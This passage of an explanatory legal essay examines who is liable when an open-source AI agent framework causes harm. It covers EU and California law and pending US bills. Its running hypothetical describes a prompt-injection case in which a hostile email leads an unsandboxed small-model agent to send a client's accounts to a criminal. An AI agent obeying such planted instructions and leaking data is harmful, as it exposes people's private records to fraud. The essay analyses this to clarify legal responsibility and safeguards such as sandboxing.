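Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from defending themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which the governor approved on 13 October 2025, introduced the rule, and its text appears in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*.

Mondaq's *California eliminates the autonomous AI defense* describes the law as narrow but targeted. The law does not create a new kind of claim, so the victim still has to prove negligence or some other wrong. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, couldn't have foreseen it, or share the blame with someone else.

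So the bookkeeper could not argue in court that her agent decided on its own to send the folder. She could argue that the maintainers should have turned on the sandbox by default, and they could argue that she ignored their advice about weak models. The law does not exempt open-source developers, but a framework with no model attached may not meet the law's definition of AI, since the model does the inferring.

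### Bills in Congress

The AI LEAD Act would change American maintainers' legal position the most. Senator Dick Durbin introduced it in the U.S. Senate as *S. 2937* (2025) on 29 September, with Senator Josh Hawley as a co-sponsor. It would let victims sue the developers of AI systems in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about a product, or an unreasonably dangerous product.

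The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* defines AI systems and developers very broadly. An AI system includes software that facilitates actions using almost any computational method, and a developer is anyone who designs or codes such a system for their own use or someone else's. The bill has no exemption for free software, so a volunteer who wrote an agent framework would seem to qualify as a developer.

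A victim could then argue that a reasonable alternative design, such as sandboxing by default or refusing to run the weak model, would have prevented the harm. The maintainers could not rely on terms that unreasonably limited their liability.

The bill treats users, whom it calls deployers, differently. A user would be liable as a developer only if she substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it contrary to its intended purpose. Running a weak model against the maintainers' written advice might count as misuse, which would give maintainers a good reason to state their advice clearly. But if the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, as could easily happen with a volunteer framework, the user might have to pay in the developer's place. The bookkeeper would then owe compensation for a design she had no part in, and could try to recover the money from the insolvent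 or unreachable developer.

None of this is law. On 3 August, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed the bill as introduced, along with Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, which would give some AI developers conditional immunity from civil claims.

Several other proposals followed in the autumn:

- In September, Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would give AI firms a duty of care and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
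- On 1 October, Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported on a bill from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy that would make the developers and operators of AI agents liable, in both criminal and civil law, for hacking incidents.
- On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, as Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, describes.

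More legislation may come in January, when Democrats take control of Congress. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reports that they are working on company liability, among other subjects. Framework maintainers' liability may depend on whether the bills define "developer" to include people who write free software around someone else's model.

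### A client sues over a leaked folder

Suppose a volunteer who belongs to no organisation publishes an agent framework for free. The bookkeeper's nephew installs it for her with a 9-billion-parameter model and connects it to her inbox. A hostile email arrives, and the agent sends the accounts of her client Lee to a criminal. The criminal uses them to trick Lee into paying a fake invoice for 3,000 euros, which Lee now wants back.

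If they live in the EU, Lee's best claim is against the bookkeeper. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), she is probably the "controller" of his personal data, because she decides how and why to use it. She must keep it appropriately secure, and Lee can claim compensation if she doesn't. In a 2023 case about a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the controller has to prove its security was appropriate. It also ruled that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as damage, so Lee might have a claim even if the criminal had not yet used the data.

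The bookkeeper would have trouble proving that her security was appropriate. She gave a small model access to untrusted mail and client files without a sandbox, although the dangers were well known. She might have a stronger case if she had run the same model in a sandbox with outgoing mail blocked, because the court would look at her protections as a whole.

Lee has almost no claim against the volunteer. The product liability directive exempts the framework and does not cover leaks. The volunteer is neither a controller nor a processor under the GDPR, because she never handled Lee's data. He could try a negligence claim under national law, but many countries restrict claims for purely financial loss between strangers.

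If everyone lives in California and the loss is $3,000, the bookkeeper is again the obvious defendant. Lee could sue her for negligence, and for breach of contract if she had promised to keep his records confidential. Her choice of model would be evidence of carelessness, especially if the framework's documentation advised against it. She could not defend herself by saying that the agent acted autonomously, but she could say that she trusted her nephew to set it up properly, which might shift some of the blame to him but not all of it.

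Lee's stolen $3,000 also makes his case easier than it would be after a leak with no visible consequences. In 2021, the US Supreme Court ruled that people suing for damages in federal court need a concrete injury, and that a risk of future harm alone is usually not enough.

A claim against the volunteer would probably fail because she had no relationship with Lee, but no court has ruled on such a case. If she did lose, she could have to pay more than her share of the blame, because in California any defendant who shares fault can be made to pay the victim's entire financial loss. A wealthy foundation has more reason to worry about this than a volunteer with little money. Even a defendant who wins may have to pay a lawyer.

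### If a company hosts the agent

Now suppose the bookkeeper pays a company to run the framework for her. To keep its prices low, the company chooses a small model and leaves the sandbox off. Lee can then sue the company too.

In the EU, the company is probably a "processor", which handles personal data on the bookkeeper's behalf and has its own duty to keep that data secure. If both are at fault, Lee can claim the full amount from either, and they can then divide the cost between themselves. Paying for a service does not relieve the bookkeeper of responsibility, since the GDPR also requires her to choose a processor that offers sufficient guarantees of security.

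The product liability directive still doesn't cover the leak, but the company could be liable under it for other harm. If the agent deleted the bookkeeper's family photos, she could claim compensation without proving carelessness, because the company supplied the software commercially and chose the model. If she had connected her own model account, the company could argue that it had only allowed the connection. She would then have to show that the hosted framework itself was defective. The volunteer would be exempt in both cases.

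The result would be less certain if the maintainers sold the hosting themselves. The hosted service would clearly be commercial, and the free download might be too, because under the Cyber Resilience Act, offering free software in order to sell other services through it can count as commercial activity.

In California, the company's terms could limit what it owes the bookkeeper but not what it owes Lee. Because the company would be in business, Lee could also try a product liability claim, although the company would reply that it sells a service, not a product. Its choice of a weak model to save money would look worse to a jury than a volunteer's decision to let users choose the model.

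### Whether a warning or a refusal protects maintainers

The choice between warning and refusing makes little legal difference to a volunteer maintainer in the EU, because the main rules do not apply to them. It matters more to companies and to American maintainers. Legal scholars have long disagreed about how much a warning should excuse.

American judges often consult the *Restatement of Torts*, a summary of the law by leading scholars. The 1965 volume on product liability, led by William Prosser, allows a seller to assume that people will read and follow a warning. Under the stricter 1998 version, by James Henderson and Aaron Twerski, a manufacturer that can reasonably design a danger out of a product should do so instead of leaving a significant risk and warning about it.

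Howard Latin argued for the stricter view in *"Good" Warnings, Bad Products, and Cognitive Limitations* (1994). He pointed out that people overlook, misunderstand and forget even well-written warnings, so a manufacturer should not escape liability by adding a warning to a product it could have made safer. The economist W. Kip Viscusi has viewed warnings more favourably. In experiments with Wesley Magat in the 1980s, people who saw clearer labels on products such as bleach were more likely to say they would take precautions.

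The evidence on agents mostly supports Latin's doubts about warnings. A victim's lawyer could cite Anthropic's study, in which testers rejected only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, and ask why the maintainers expected a line in the documentation to work. Under the EU's new product liability directive, which covers commercial products, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

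The law does not necessarily require maintainers to refuse weak models. A safer design has to be reasonable, and refusing a model can make users pay more or give up privacy. A court might well find that running agents in a sandbox by default was the reasonable precaution.

Refusing some models could also create new legal risks for maintainers. In 1969, a California appeal court allowed a woman to sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* after she slipped in shoes that carried the magazine's seal of approval. The publisher had neither made nor sold the shoes, but it had presented itself as having checked them. A framework that told users a model was "approved" could invite a similar claim if its maintainers had tested the model carelessly. A volunteer whose users lost data would be better placed to defend such a claim, because the publisher had endorsed products for profit and the woman was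 physically injured.

Maintainers can reduce their legal risk by saying only which test a model failed, without approving other models. They would also need to keep the test up to date, because a court could find them careless if people still relied on an old result.

A refusal with an override gives maintainers better evidence than a plain warning if a user later sues them. The setting in her configuration file would show that someone had turned off a specific protection, although she could reply that her nephew did it without telling her. This would be much weaker evidence against Lee, who never saw the setting and could not change it.
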